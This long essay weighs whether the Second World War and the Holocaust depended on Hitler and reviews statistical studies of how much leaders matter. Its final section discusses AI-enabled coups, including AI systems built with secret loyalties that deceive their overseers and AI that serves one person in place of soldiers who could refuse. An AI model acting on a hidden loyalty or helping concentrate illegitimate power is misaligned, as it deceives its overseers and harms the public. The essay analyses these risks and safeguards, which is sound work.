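Mueller concludes that there would have been no Second World War in Europe if Hitler had died in the Beer Hall Putsch, his failed coup of 1923, where a bullet killed the man next to him. This counterfactual requires only a small change to history, which is a strength, but much of Mueller's evidence concerns a later date. Göring and Ribbentrop owed their positions to Hitler, so neither would have been likely to govern Germany if he had died in 1923. Their views are evidence of what might have happened if he had died in 1938, but for 1923 we need to know what conservative politicians and generals would have done with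 a Germany that had never had a Nazi government.

Public opinion is weaker evidence than it seems that the war depended on Hitler. Germans dreaded war in September 1938 and fought one a year later, so their dread did not stop a government determined to fight. Their dread shows that the public did not push Hitler into war, but not that another leader would have needed his popularity to start one.

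### A different war in the 1940s

Historians who give Hitler a smaller role usually begin with the Treaty of Versailles, which took territory from Germany and restricted its army. Richard Evans told Rees in an interview that large parts of the military elite wanted another war to regain what Germany had lost. Some officers planned to overthrow Hitler in 1938 because they thought the army wasn't ready. Although Evans dislikes historical what-ifs, he thinks that without Hitler a war might well have come in the 1940s, once the officers thought the army was ready.

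The historian Richard Overy told Rees that "without Hitler no war" is a vast oversimplification. He emphasises the damage the First World War did to the international order, the ambitions of Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union, and the British and French decision to fight over Poland. In his view, Hitler did not want to fight the Western powers in September 1939.

Overy's account helps explain why the war began when it did, but it does not refute Mueller, because a general war that September depended both on Hitler's decision to invade Poland and on Britain and France's decision not to abandon it. Overy himself says that history would have taken a very different turn if Hitler had really made no more demands after Munich.

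Kershaw is more cautious than Mueller. When Rees asked him whether a general European war would have come by 1939 under another nationalist leader, he said that "quite conceivably" it would not. He expects such a leader would have tried to recover lost territory, and he notes that the armed forces strongly supported rearmament. But by the late 1930s much of the elite wanted to dominate central Europe without fighting a war that Germany might lose.

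These historians therefore disagree much less about 1939 than about the following decade. The generals' reluctance cannot settle that disagreement, because a general who never wanted another world war and a general who wanted four more years to prepare for one would both have advised Hitler to wait. We would need to know what the generals planned to do once Germany had finished rearming, which Overy dates to 1943 or 1944. Even that would be hard to interpret, because Hitler was partly responsible for the pace of rearmament.

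The war in China did not depend on Hitler, since Japan invaded in 1937 without any help from him. But John Lukacs argues in *Seventy Years Later* (The American Scholar) that Japan would not have attacked the European colonies in South-East Asia if Germany had not first conquered France and the Netherlands. If he is right, the spread of the war across the world did depend on Hitler.

### Who drove the genocide

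The best-known slogan in the debate about the Holocaust is the title of American essayist Milton Himmelfarb's 1984 Commentary article, *No Hitler, no Holocaust*. He argued that the Holocaust required Hitler as well as antisemitism, and that traditional Christian hostility to Jews could not explain it.

The first part of this argument is sound, since Europe had centuries of antisemitism without a genocide on this scale. But that shows only that something besides antisemitism was needed. It might have been a world war, a modern police state or the collapse of German democracy, any of which someone other than Hitler might have exploited.

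Historians of the genocide have long divided into two camps. The London Review of Books' *Hitler and the Final Solution* describes intentionalists as seeing an unbroken chain of causes that begins with the young Hitler's hatred of Jews. Functionalists, also called structuralists, think the genocide developed step by step out of competition within the regime. The German historian Hans Mommsen called this process cumulative radicalisation. Rival officials won favour by proposing harsher measures, and each measure created problems that the next, harsher one was supposed to solve.

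Much evidence supports the functionalists' description. Kershaw (1993), in *Working Towards the Führer*, writes that Hitler disliked reading documents and often did not appear until lunchtime. His cabinet had stopped meeting by early 1938. That October the head of his chancellery had to beg for an appointment to discuss urgent business that had been piling up for almost seven weeks. In 1934 an official in the food ministry had said that everyone had a duty to "work towards the Führer" by guessing what he would want, rather than waiting for instructions.

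Hitler asked only that his regional governors in occupied Poland be able to report after ten years that their territories were completely German. Two of them, Albert Forster and Arthur Greiser, competed to finish first. Greiser had already recommended killing 100,000 Jews when, in May 1942, he proposed killing 35,000 Poles who had incurable tuberculosis. Other officials thought Hitler should decide, but Greiser replied that there was no need to ask, because Hitler had told him to use his own judgement about the Jews.

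Officials who did such things without orders might still not have done them without Hitler. Greiser and Forster were competing for his approval, and they knew roughly what he approved of. Under a leader who wanted something else, equally ambitious officials would probably have competed to provide that instead.

This is why Kershaw can accept much of the functionalists' account and still agree with Himmelfarb. He thinks Hitler united the regime's factions, gave them a vision to act on, and assured them that he would approve of even their most inhumane ideas. In the interview that Rees published as *Hitler and the Holocaust*, Kershaw calls Himmler, the head of the SS, the architect of the genocide and his deputy Reinhard Heydrich the master builder, but says that Hitler commissioned it. He adds that officials could not deport Jews from Germany without Hitler's permission. He therefore calls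 Hitler a necessary but not sufficient cause. In *The Challenge of Confronting Hitler's Moral Stain on Europe*, Kershaw says it is as absurd to deny that Hitler was central to the war and the Holocaust as it is to reduce them to one man's actions.

The case that Hitler was necessary is much weaker for the persecution of Jews than for the genocide. An essay in the New York Review of Books notes that Germany's main conservative party had been a centre of hostility to Jews since 1892. According to the historian Saul Friedländer, whose book the essay discusses, most Germans easily accepted the segregation of Jews but shied away from widespread violence against them. Hitler and the core of his party believed that only a struggle to the death against the Jews could save Germany. Many German politicians might have passed laws against Jews, but far fewer would have tried to kill them all.

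None of this makes Greiser or Himmler less responsible, any more than a second assassin would excuse the first.

### Removing Hitler in 1919, 1933 or 1939

In 1919 German army intelligence sent Hitler to report on the German Workers' Party, a small group founded by a locksmith named Anton Drexler. Hitler joined it and was its leader by 1921. The National Interest's *Kill the Fuhrer* concludes that Germany would probably have had a far-right working-class party anyway, because this one existed before him. The Depression would also still have come. According to The Independent, the Depression turned voters against the existing parties and drove many unemployed people to the Communists, which frightened the middle class.

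If Hitler had never entered politics, the actual war and genocide would almost certainly not have happened, because too much of both came from his particular aims. But he entered politics in 1919, twenty years before the invasion of Poland, and nobody can say who would have led the German right during those years without him. It might have been someone harmless, or a more patient nationalist who rearmed for longer and fought a war he could win.

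The change required in January 1933 is even smaller. The New York Review of Books summarises the historian Henry Turner's book about that month. In the November 1932 election, the Nazis lost two million votes and 34 seats. They were short of money, a senior leader had resigned, and by New Year's Day respected journals were calling Hitler a spent force. Then Franz von Papen, a former chancellor who wanted revenge on his successor, Kurt von Schleicher, offered Hitler an alliance. Papen misled the elderly President Hindenburg about Hitler's demands. On 28 January Hindenburg refused to dissolve parliament, which ended Schleicher's government, and two days later Hindenburg made Hitler chancellor.

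Kershaw agrees that Hitler's appointment as chancellor was not inevitable. In a passage of his biography reproduced in the blog post *Ian Kershaw* (2024), he writes that Hitler might never have become chancellor if Hindenburg had granted Schleicher's request. He thinks miscalculation by people close to power did more to put Hitler in office than anything Hitler did. The appointment therefore depended on Papen about as much as on Hitler, although Papen's grudge does not explain why Germany later invaded the Soviet Union.

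Turner goes further and claims that a military government could have taken over instead and would have prevented both the world war and the Holocaust. He expects it to have fought only a short war with Poland over the frontier. The reviewer is sceptical, because the army resented other parts of the Versailles treaty too, and a quick victory might have encouraged it to want more. Turner's claim about the appointment is far more secure than his claim about its consequences, because it depends on a single decision by President Hindenburg, not on a prediction of what a German government would have done for the next ten years. Hitler would also still have led the largest party in parliament, so he might have become chancellor later, though Kershaw thinks his movement might have broken up first.

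By the time Georg Elser's beer-hall bomb narrowly missed Hitler in November 1939, Germany had conquered Poland and was at war with Britain and France. Steinweis (2018), in *The Idea of Eliminating the Leadership Would Not Let me Rest*, says we cannot know who would have replaced Hitler or whether the regime would have changed course. Robson (2015), in *It happened today*, thinks Germans might have rallied behind a successor as ruthless as Hitler, though probably less daring.

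The war had already begun when Elser's bomb exploded in November 1939, but killing Hitler then might have prevented most of it. Hitler had secretly ordered an offensive in the west to begin within days, and only bad weather delayed it until the spring. Several of his generals had serious doubts about it. His designated heir, Göring, had wanted to negotiate over Poland, and British agents were trying to contact German officers who opposed the war. A compromise peace was at least possible. However, the German Resistance Memorial Center's *Georg Elser and the Assassination Attempt of November 8, 1939* states that Elser also meant to kill Göring and Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. If he had killed all three, we could not have attributed any change in policy to Hitler's absence alone.

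The genocide also still depended largely on decisions not yet made. Germany ruled about two million Polish Jews by then and was treating them more and more brutally, but the systematic mass shootings began with the invasion of the Soviet Union in June 1941. A successor who never invaded might have let enormous numbers of Jews die in ghettos or during deportations without trying to kill every Jew in Europe. Kershaw told Rees that by 1941 and 1942 the police apparatus had a momentum of its own. Hitler's death in the spring of 1942 would therefore have been much less likely to stop the killing than his death in 1939.

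The table gives a rough judgement of how likely each outcome would have been in the three cases:

| Outcome | Hitler absent from 1919 | Hitler not appointed in January 1933 | Hitler killed in November 1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some European war by 1950 | Uncertain | Uncertain, though a short war with Poland is plausible | Already happening |
| A war as large as the actual one, including an invasion of the Soviet Union | Very unlikely | Unlikely, unless he took power later | Uncertain |
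| Official persecution of German Jews | Quite possible | Quite possible | Already happening |
| The murder of about six million Jews | Very unlikely | Unlikely, unless he took power later | Less likely than with Hitler alive |

Historians who seem to contradict one another are often making claims that belong in different cells of the table. Evans's claim about a war in the 1940s belongs in the top row and Himmelfarb's slogan in the bottom row, so both could be right.

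### Stalin, Lenin and longer chains

Stephen Kotkin makes a similar claim about Stalin in the first volume of his biography, *Paradoxes of Power* (2014). From the end of 1929, Stalin forced most Soviet peasants into collective farms, and the famine that followed killed more than five million people. Kotkin argues that if Stalin had died in the 1920s, the chance of forced collectivisation on this scale would have been close to zero. Almost all leading Bolsheviks disliked private farming, but he thinks only Stalin had the will to impose collective farms on the whole countryside and persist despite revolt and famine.

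Kotkin's evidence is better than Mueller's in one respect, because we know what other powerful people thought of the policy at the time. Nikolai Bukharin and Alexei Rykov, who were among the most powerful men in the party, argued against Stalin's methods. But the party's ideology and the grain shortages of 1927 and 1928 would have put pressure on any Soviet leader, and another leader might well have seized grain or taxed the peasants harshly. Kotkin's claim is convincing for the rapid collectivisation of an entire country, but not for the mistreatment of peasants in general.

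According to Kershaw, Stalin rose through a party machine that existed before him and survived him, whereas the Nazis had no doctrine apart from Hitler and no procedure for replacing him. If Kotkin and Kershaw are both right, the Soviet dictatorship could have continued without Stalin but might not have adopted its worst policy.

In a 2010 post for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan imagines that Lenin died of a stroke in mid-1917, instead of having his first one in 1922. Caplan thinks the Bolsheviks would then have cooperated with Russia's new government and never come to power. He argues that without their example, people elsewhere would have feared communism less, so Hitler would not have taken over Germany and there would have been no Second World War.

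To support the first step, Caplan cites an April 1917 vote in which the party's committee in Petrograd, the capital, rejected Lenin's call for immediate socialist revolution by 13 to two. But this is evidence about what would have happened if Lenin had died that April, and by the middle of the year he had won much of the party over. Better evidence is that two of his closest colleagues, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, still opposed an armed uprising in October, when Lenin was pressing for one.

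Caplan's readers disputed other steps. One thought that angry soldiers and workers would have found another radical party to lead them. A historian pointed out that Russia had pogroms and France had the Dreyfus affair, in which the army convicted an innocent Jewish officer of treason, long before anyone feared Bolshevism. Another reader suggested that without a revolution in Russia, German communists might have tried harder to start one at home. Caplan admits that something else could have gone wrong, but any one of these objections, if correct, would break his chain of events.

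His argument has at least five links. Without Lenin, the Bolsheviks do not seize power; nobody else establishes a similar regime; fear of communism is much weaker; Hitler therefore fails to take power; and without Hitler there is no world war. The last link is Mueller's entire argument. As in Lebow's Mozart example, each extra link lowers the chance of the whole story, even if we are fairly sure of every link once the earlier ones are in place:

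| Chance that each link holds | One link | Two links | Five links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 59% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 33% |
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 17% |

Someone who is 80% sure of every link should therefore be only 33% sure of the whole story. The chance of world war could have been lower than the remaining 67%, because Europe could also have stayed at peace for reasons that Caplan doesn't mention, but his argument gives no reason to expect that. Lenin's death in 1917 would very probably have prevented the Second World War, since Hitler's rise required so many accidents, but it is much harder to say whether it would have prevented an equally bad war.

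### If Hitler was indispensable

If the war and the genocide depended on Hitler, they were avoidable, and preventing them would not always have required great foresight or courage. Hindenburg could have refused Hitler the chancellorship without foreseeing Auschwitz. His personal dislike of Hitler had been enough to make him refuse until Papen persuaded him to change his mind.

If the war depended on Hitler, the German case is also weaker evidence about what usually follows defeat, national resentment and economic collapse. Those conditions would have made a catastrophe possible, but perhaps not likely. If they would have produced a world war under almost any leader, we should expect something similar wherever they recur in a powerful country. Hungary lost about two thirds of its territory after the First World War and became authoritarian, but it did not try to conquer Europe. That comparison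 helps only a little, because Hungary was too weak to try.

Mueller's argument does not establish his claim that people like Hitler are very rare. He argues that nobody else in a position to lead Germany would have done what Hitler did. That is evidence about a few dozen politicians and generals in one country, not about how many people elsewhere would do the same if they had the chance. At the age of 30 Hitler was an obscure soldier, and if the army had sent someone else to Drexler's meeting, historians might never have heard of him. Others like him may never have found a party to lead. And if Kotkin is right about Stalin, two of Europe's great powers had leaders at the same time who were willing to cause millions of deaths that their most likely replacements would have avoided.

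## How much leaders matter on average: the statistical evidence

Historians judge whether a war depended on Hitler, or collectivisation on Stalin, by studying one man and the few people who might have replaced him. Economists have studied hundreds of leaders to try to measure the usual size of the leader effect, which is the difference that having one leader rather than another makes to an outcome such as economic growth.

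Economic growth in some countries has changed sharply after a leader's death, but Jones and Olken (2005) warn in *Do Leaders Matter?* that the timing may be coincidental. They give two examples. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao and by 5.9% a year after his death. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, a guerrilla leader who set up a one-party communist state in 1975, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. Jones and Olken chose these cases because they were dramatic, and growth did not appear to change after many of the other deaths they studied.

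Countries don't get their leaders at random, so comparing leaders' records is an unreliable way to measure their effect. Coups are less likely when growth is high, and American presidents are more likely to win re-election during a boom. A leader may therefore have a good record because a strong economy kept him in office. Similarly, a new leader may seem to rescue a country only because his predecessor lost power when conditions were at their worst.

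### What a random death can reveal

Suppose a country's leaders have no influence on its economy. In any five-year period, growth has a three in four chance of averaging 4% a year and a one in four chance of averaging zero. The ruling party replaces its leader after every bad period. Three times out of four the next period is good, so growth rises by an average of three percentage points after a planned succession. The new leaders therefore wrongly appear to have caused the increase.

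Now suppose that leaders die at random moments instead. Growth rises after some deaths and falls after others, and the average change is zero. The average would also be zero if leaders did matter, because good leaders are as likely to die as bad ones. But the changes in both directions would tend to be larger. We can measure their size by squaring each change, so that rises and falls both count as positive, and taking the average:

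| Change of leader | Influence of leaders on growth | Average change in growth | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 6 |
| Planned, after a bad period | None | +3 points | 12 |
| Random death | None | 0 | 6 |
| Random death | Each adds or subtracts one point | 0 | 8 |

After leaders' random deaths, the squared changes are larger than usual only if leaders matter. After planned successions, the squared changes are twice the usual size even though leaders have no influence, because the party always replaces the leader at a low point.

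A planned succession can also hide a real leader effect, since a party usually picks someone who resembles the previous leader. If the two leaders are alike, growth will change little, however much influence each had. Random deaths do not solve this problem, because whoever chooses the successor may still pick someone similar.

### Fifty-seven deaths in office

Jones and Olken applied this reasoning to national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. They excluded assassinations, which economic trouble might provoke, and found 57 leaders who had died naturally or in accidents and whose countries had enough data. Heart disease was the most common cause of death. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

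As in the invented example, the average change was almost zero, but the squared changes around these deaths were 31% larger than normal. One statistical test gave a p-value of 0.057, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur about 6% of the time if leaders made no difference. Another gave 0.017. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average (better than about five leaders in six, on a bell curve) adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. That estimate would fall to 1.0 if every successor were the exact opposite of the leader who died, and rise if successors resembled their predecessors.

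The design passed two important checks. Growth did not predict when leaders would die, and Jones and Olken found no unusual changes in growth when they pretended that each death had happened five or six years earlier. The result is less secure, because the p-values rose to 0.07 and 0.17 when they also left out the two years after each death to exclude any temporary turmoil. The evidence that leaders affect growth is therefore fairly good, but these 57 deaths alone are not conclusive.

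### Assassins who succeeded and assassins who failed

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2007) compares successful assassination attempts on leaders with failed ones. Comparing countries that had an assassination with countries that did not would be misleading, because people are more likely to try to kill a leader when a country is already in trouble. But once an assassin has fired or a bomb has gone off, small accidents often decide whether the leader dies. Georg Elser's bomb, for example, missed Hitler by 13 minutes in 1939.

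"Hit or Miss? The Effect of Assassinations on Institutions and War" (Jones and Olken, 2009) covers 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed their target. A transition to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was killed than after an attempt on one failed, and the effect on institutions lasted at least ten years. Killing democratic leaders had no comparable effect. Successful assassinations also tended to intensify small conflicts, and weaker evidence suggests that they shortened large ones.

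These estimates depend on very few countries. Even if all 59 dead leaders had been autocrats, a difference of 13 points would amount to fewer than eight additional transitions to democracy. It is also unclear whether the difference arises because killing a dictator helps democracy or because a dictator who survives an attempt cracks down on his opponents and makes democracy less likely.

Natural deaths seem to have a different effect. *When Dictators Die*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, finds that a dictator's death in office is unlikely to create an opening for regime change. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) explains that a dictator who keeps power until he dies has usually kept his followers loyal. Those followers have privileges to protect, so they have a strong reason to agree quickly on a successor who will leave things as they are.

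Both findings can be true, because assassins also target dictators whose hold on power is weak. But this makes it harder to apply the average effect of assassinations to a particular dictator. In November 1939 Hitler had a loyal party and had just won a war in Poland. The smooth successions that usually follow a natural death may therefore be a better guide to what would have happened if Elser had succeeded.

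### Shuffling the order of leaders

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, devised a test that uses all leaders instead of only those who died in office. Any list of leaders will seem to explain some of a country's growth, because some of them happen to govern in good times. To find out how much of this is luck, they shuffled the order of the leaders within each country while keeping each leader's time in office the same length. If leaders matter, the real order should fit the growth figures better than most of the shuffled ones.

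Suppose a country grows by 5%, 5% and 1% in three years, with leader A governing for the first two and leader B for the third. Growth is the same in both of A's years, so knowing who governed explains all the variation. If we instead assign the first year to B and the last two to A, A has one year of 5% and one of 1%, and the leaders explain only a quarter of the variation. This comparison proves nothing for one country with two leaders, because the real order would fit better half the time by luck. The test becomes powerful when it combines many leaders and countries.

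Using growth figures from 1876 to 2010, Berry and Fowler found that leaders seemed to explain 27.5% of the variation in growth. When they shuffled the order of the leaders 1,000 times, the shuffled leaders still seemed to explain 24.4% on average. The gap is small, but only three of the shuffles matched or exceeded the real result, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The gap understates how much leaders matter, because a real leader effect also improves the fit of the shuffled orders, though by less. Berry and Fowler used simulations to estimate that a gap of this size means leaders account for about 24% of the variation in growth within countries. They concluded that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 points to annual growth, almost exactly what Jones and Olken had found. The match may be partly accidental, because Berry and Fowler seem to have multiplied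 24% by 6 points, the standard deviation of growth. If the 24% is a share of the variance, as such figures usually are, they should have multiplied by its square root, which gives almost 3 points. Correcting this would raise the estimate but wouldn't weaken the evidence that leaders matter.

If voters or generals remove leaders after bad years, growth will line up with changes of leader even if leaders have no effect on it. This can mislead the shuffling method but not the one based on random deaths. Berry and Fowler checked for this problem and found that growth had only a weak effect on how long leaders lasted, too weak to produce many false results. They also point out that a sudden death may disrupt the economy whoever takes over, which is a weakness of the random-deaths method. They cite a finding that growth falls by an average of 0.2 points a year after such deaths, which suggests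 some disruption.

This evidence doesn't identify which leaders were good. If growth varies by 6 points from year to year, the average over nine years has a margin of error of about 2 points (6 divided by the square root of 9), more than the 1.5 points that Jones and Olken attribute to a good leader. Easterly and Pennings (*Leader Value Added*, 2020) estimated the contribution of each national leader since 1950 and found that few had a statistically significant effect. They consider average growth during a leader's rule largely useless as a measure of that leader's contribution. The 1.7% average growth under Mao is therefore poor evidence about him, although there is plenty of other evidence.

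### Able and inbred monarchs

In European monarchies, the quality of rulers was also partly a matter of chance, because heirs usually took the throne whether or not they were fit for it. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) studies 339 reigns in 13 states from about 1000 to 1800. It uses grades of each ruler's intelligence that Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist, published in 1913. Woods also graded how well each state had done, and found that abler rulers tended to have more successful states. But this may be circular, since a historian might call a king able because his kingdom prospered.

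Ottinger and Voigtländer got around this problem by using inbreeding in royal families, who married their relatives for centuries without knowing that it could harm their children's mental abilities. The coefficient of inbreeding is the chance that a person's two copies of a gene both come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25% for a child of first cousins and 25% for a child of siblings. Carlos II of Spain had a coefficient of 25.4%, although his parents were only uncle and niece, because many of his earlier ancestors had also married relatives. He did not talk until he was four, and Spain declined during his reign. Carlos III, who came to the throne in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9%, and Spain flourished.

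In the 209 reigns with data on both inbreeding and territory, one standard deviation more inbreeding lowered a ruler's grade for ability by 0.29 standard deviations and reduced the state's territory by 4.7% over the reign. If inbreeding affected territory only through ability, then one standard deviation more ability increased territory by 4.7 / 0.29, or about 16%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 25%. By a similar calculation, it increased the number of people living in the state's cities by 14%.

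The calculation would be wrong if inbreeding were connected with a state's fortunes in some other way. For example, dynasties in trouble might have married relatives for safety and passed their troubles on to their children. To test this, Ottinger and Voigtländer excluded inbreeding due to the marriage of the ruler's own parents and used only inbreeding from earlier generations. The estimate for territory was then 21%, though less precise. Woods's prejudices also make the result more credible. He believed that marriages among successful royal families produced better rulers, so if this influenced his grades, he would have been too generous to the inbred kings.

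Of the four studies, this one comes closest to explaining why leaders matter, because it measures a personal quality instead of just the change from one leader to another. However, that quality is intelligence, and the study's measure of success includes taking land from other states. Able monarchs fought fewer foreign wars than other monarchs but won more of their battles.

### Rulers with and without constraints

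All four studies found larger effects among rulers who faced fewer constraints:

| Source of evidence | Rulers with fewer constraints | Rulers with more constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Natural and accidental deaths | Growth changed after the deaths of 29 autocrats (p = 0.02) | No effect detected for 22 democratic leaders (p = 0.46) |
| Assassinations | Democracy 13 points more likely after an autocrat's death | No comparable effect |
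| Shuffled leaders | Some evidence in 29 lasting autocracies (p = 0.05) | No evidence in 35 lasting democracies (p = 0.51) |
| Inbred monarchs | Ability strongly affected territory and city population | Ability made almost no difference |

The same pattern appears among autocracies. Jones and Olken found a clear effect for nine autocrats who ruled without political parties (p = 0.001) and no clear effect for 15 whose countries had parties (p = 0.60). Ottinger and Voigtländer found that the monarch's ability mattered about as much in England as in France or Spain until 1600, but stopped mattering over the next century, when Parliament fought a civil war against one king and drove out another. They suggest that the growth of parliaments in northern Europe may have protected those states from the effects of inbreeding among their rulers.

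This pattern is consistent, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that leaders matter at all. The timing of a leader's death and the degree of a king's inbreeding were matters of chance, but which countries had parliaments was not. Countries with strong parliaments may have differed in other ways that also made the ruler less important, such as having richer merchants or better officials.

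The samples are also small, and failing to detect an effect among democrats doesn't prove that it is smaller than among autocrats. In Jones and Olken's other test, the p-values were fairly close, at 0.04 for autocrats and 0.11 for democrats, though the gap was much wider when they left out the year after each death. Easterly and Pennings, however, found that leaders of non-democratic countries were no more likely than democratic leaders to have a significant effect on growth.

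Even if the pattern is real, its cause is unclear. Constraints may prevent a bad leader from doing much damage, or elections may select leaders so similar that replacing one with another changes little. Berry and Fowler point out that their test cannot distinguish between these explanations. If democracies are safe mainly because they rarely elect dangerous people, they may have little protection if they do elect a tyrant.

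Leaders can also remove their own constraints. Hitler became chancellor under a democratic constitution and had absolute power within two years. Jones and Olken classified each leader by the country's institutions in the year before his death, so leaders who came to power in democracies and then destroyed them could count as autocrats. Ottinger and Voigtländer avoided this problem by measuring constraints in the years before each reign began. Their result is therefore better evidence that existing limits protect a state from its ruler, at least if those limits survive. Their survival is less certain in a world with advanced AI.

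Constraints limit good leaders as well as bad ones, so they are not always beneficial. Jones and Olken suggest that democratic institutions might have prevented Machel's disastrous policies, but might also have prevented Deng Xiaoping's successful reforms in China.

### From average effects to catastrophes

None of the four studies measured whether rulers had malevolent traits or how many people they killed. The outcomes the studies did measure can give a very misleading picture of a tyrant. For example, judged by territory alone, Hitler was one of the most successful rulers in European history until 1942.

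The growth figures also miss some of the worst events. Mao is among Jones and Olken's 57 leaders, but they compared only the five years on either side of his death in 1976, and the famine of the Great Leap Forward had ended about ten years before that period began. Their list leaves out Stalin, because it includes no Soviet leaders, and Hitler, because he killed himself. Rulers who start disastrous wars may be less likely to die peacefully in office, in which case a study of natural deaths will miss many of the people we most want to know about.

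Jones and Olken looked for changes in armed conflict after leaders' deaths and found none. But they note that wars are rare enough that their sample may have been too small to detect an effect, so this result may not be strong evidence against the idea that wars depend on individual rulers.

A modest average effect is also compatible with a few leaders having enormous effects. *Leader Value Added* points out that Jones and Olken assumed that the quality of leaders follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 points of growth. But suppose instead that 99 leaders in 100 make no difference whatever, and that the remaining one raises or lowers growth by 15 points a year. The standard deviation is again 1.5, because the square root of 0.01 × 15² is 1.5:

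| | Bell curve | Rare extremes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of leader effects | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| Leaders who change growth by at least 1 point | About 50% | 1% |
| Leaders who change growth by at least 10 points | Practically none | 1% |

The estimate of 1.5 points fits a bell curve of leader effects, in which almost every change of leader matters slightly and none is catastrophic. It also fits a distribution in which most changes of leader are irrelevant and a few are decisive. The estimate therefore can't rule out a leader with an enormous effect or prove that one existed. Collecting a few more cases would not help much, because a small sample can easily miss rare extreme leaders. If one leader in 100 were extreme, a random sample of 57 would contain none 56% of the time.

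The studies are more useful against the opposite view, which Tolstoy held, that leaders only put their names to events that would have happened anyway. If that were true, economies should not change course when a leader happens to have a heart attack. Growth is also a hard test of a leader's influence, because it depends on the decisions of millions of people, whereas a ruler has much more direct control over whether to invade a neighbour. Mueller's claim that another German leader would have kept the peace is therefore worth taking seriously. But the evidence for it has to come from what Göring, the generals and the conservative politicians wanted, because an average over hundreds of other leaders contains no information about them.

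Berry and Fowler's test of chief executives has the same limits. It found little evidence that they influence their firms' performance, but it used measures such as cash flow, investment and return on assets. The finding is not reassuring about the heads of AI companies, because one of them could have no detectable effect on any of these measures and still be the person who decides whether to release a dangerous model.

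## Whether AI would remove the limits on past rulers

Even rulers who faced no parliament, party or court have needed other people to carry out their orders. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that AI could end this dependence. If they are right, a future dictator could have more power than Hitler or Stalin did, and we may learn little about how that dictator's rule would end from how Hitler's and Stalin's did.

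### Soldiers, officials and workers who can refuse

Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Someone planning a coup has to win over soldiers first. Established democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

With AI, one person or a small group could hold power that has always required the cooperation of thousands, but only if several conditions are met. AI must become able to do the work of those thousands, including physical work through robots. Someone must be able to make the AI systems obey that person or group. Governments, armies or companies must use the systems in place of people, and nobody else can have AI good enough to stop whoever controls them.

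Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't think this is bound to happen. They expect strong pressure to make AI systems follow the law, especially in armies. But they think competition between states, or an emergency such as a war, could lead states to adopt these systems in a hurry. A head of state who already commands the army also has a legitimate reason to want its AI systems to obey him.

In April 2025 they thought the AI their argument requires was much more advanced than anything available. That gap has since narrowed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI writes much of his company's code and that some of the best engineers he knows leave almost all their coding to it. No army has replaced most of its soldiers with AI, so engineers at AI companies may lose their power to refuse well before soldiers do.

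Two failed coups support the claim that refusal can stop a seizure of power. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and made Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, chancellor. The regular army would not fight them, but civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, a general strike paralysed the city, and he gave up after about four days. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed.

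Refusal has been much less reliable at preventing atrocities. In May 1989 a Chinese general, Xu Qinxian, refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, and in June the army killed at least hundreds of people. The mass killings that Althaus and his co-authors counted also depended on people who could refuse. Some people do have limits to how inhumane they will be, and Amodei says this makes autocracies less repressive than they might be, but Hitler, Stalin and Mao all found enough people who would obey. AI might therefore affect who can seize power more than whether a ruler can find willing killers.

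### Three sources of danger

The simplest danger Forethought describes is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. A leader might ask for such AI without planning a coup. An executive may want AI workers who follow every legal instruction because they are more productive, and a president may want a civil service that does what he was elected to do. An army might train its systems to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first, and its officers would then find out during a constitutional crisis which one the systems obey.

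AI systems could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve one party while working for another. A senior figure at an AI company is the most likely person to arrange this. By 2025, researchers had trained models to hide their aims, but the deception was crude and easy to find. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that such deception will become harder to detect, particularly if AI does most of the development work and few employees are left to notice anything odd.

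Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's. If many groups had equally good systems, they could keep one another in check. But companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them, and a lead of a few months could become enormous if AI greatly speeds up AI research. The most dangerous abilities may never reach the public, for good reasons, and then only a small number of executives and officials would have access to them.

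Replacing people with AI need not weaken the limits on rulers. Human soldiers vary in courage and obedience, and some wait to see what the others do, while identical AI systems would be more likely to all obey or all refuse. If designers could make such systems reliably refuse illegal orders, a would-be dictator would face wider refusal than Kapp did. But that rule would be hard to write, because the two sides in a constitutional crisis usually disagree about what is legal.

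Forethought recommends training AI to follow the law, having outsiders check it for secret loyalties, and giving several independent groups access to the best systems. It also proposes that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Amodei similarly fears having too few "fingers on the button". Gibbons has a similar worry about the American president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, although even there, officers have to carry out the order.

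### When the ruler dies

Even the dictators who escaped their enemies eventually grew old and died. In *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan excerpts his chapter on the risk of lasting totalitarian rule. He notes that killing inside the Soviet Union fell greatly after Stalin died, and that Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives after Mao. Hitler's regime ended in military defeat within thirteen years. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short or whether the world was lucky.

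He thinks the answer depends mainly on succession. A totalitarian state that competes with freer ones must let its future leaders learn about the outside world or fall behind, but what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. He therefore thinks the greatest dangers are technology that solves the succession problem and movement toward world government, which would leave no freer states to compete with.

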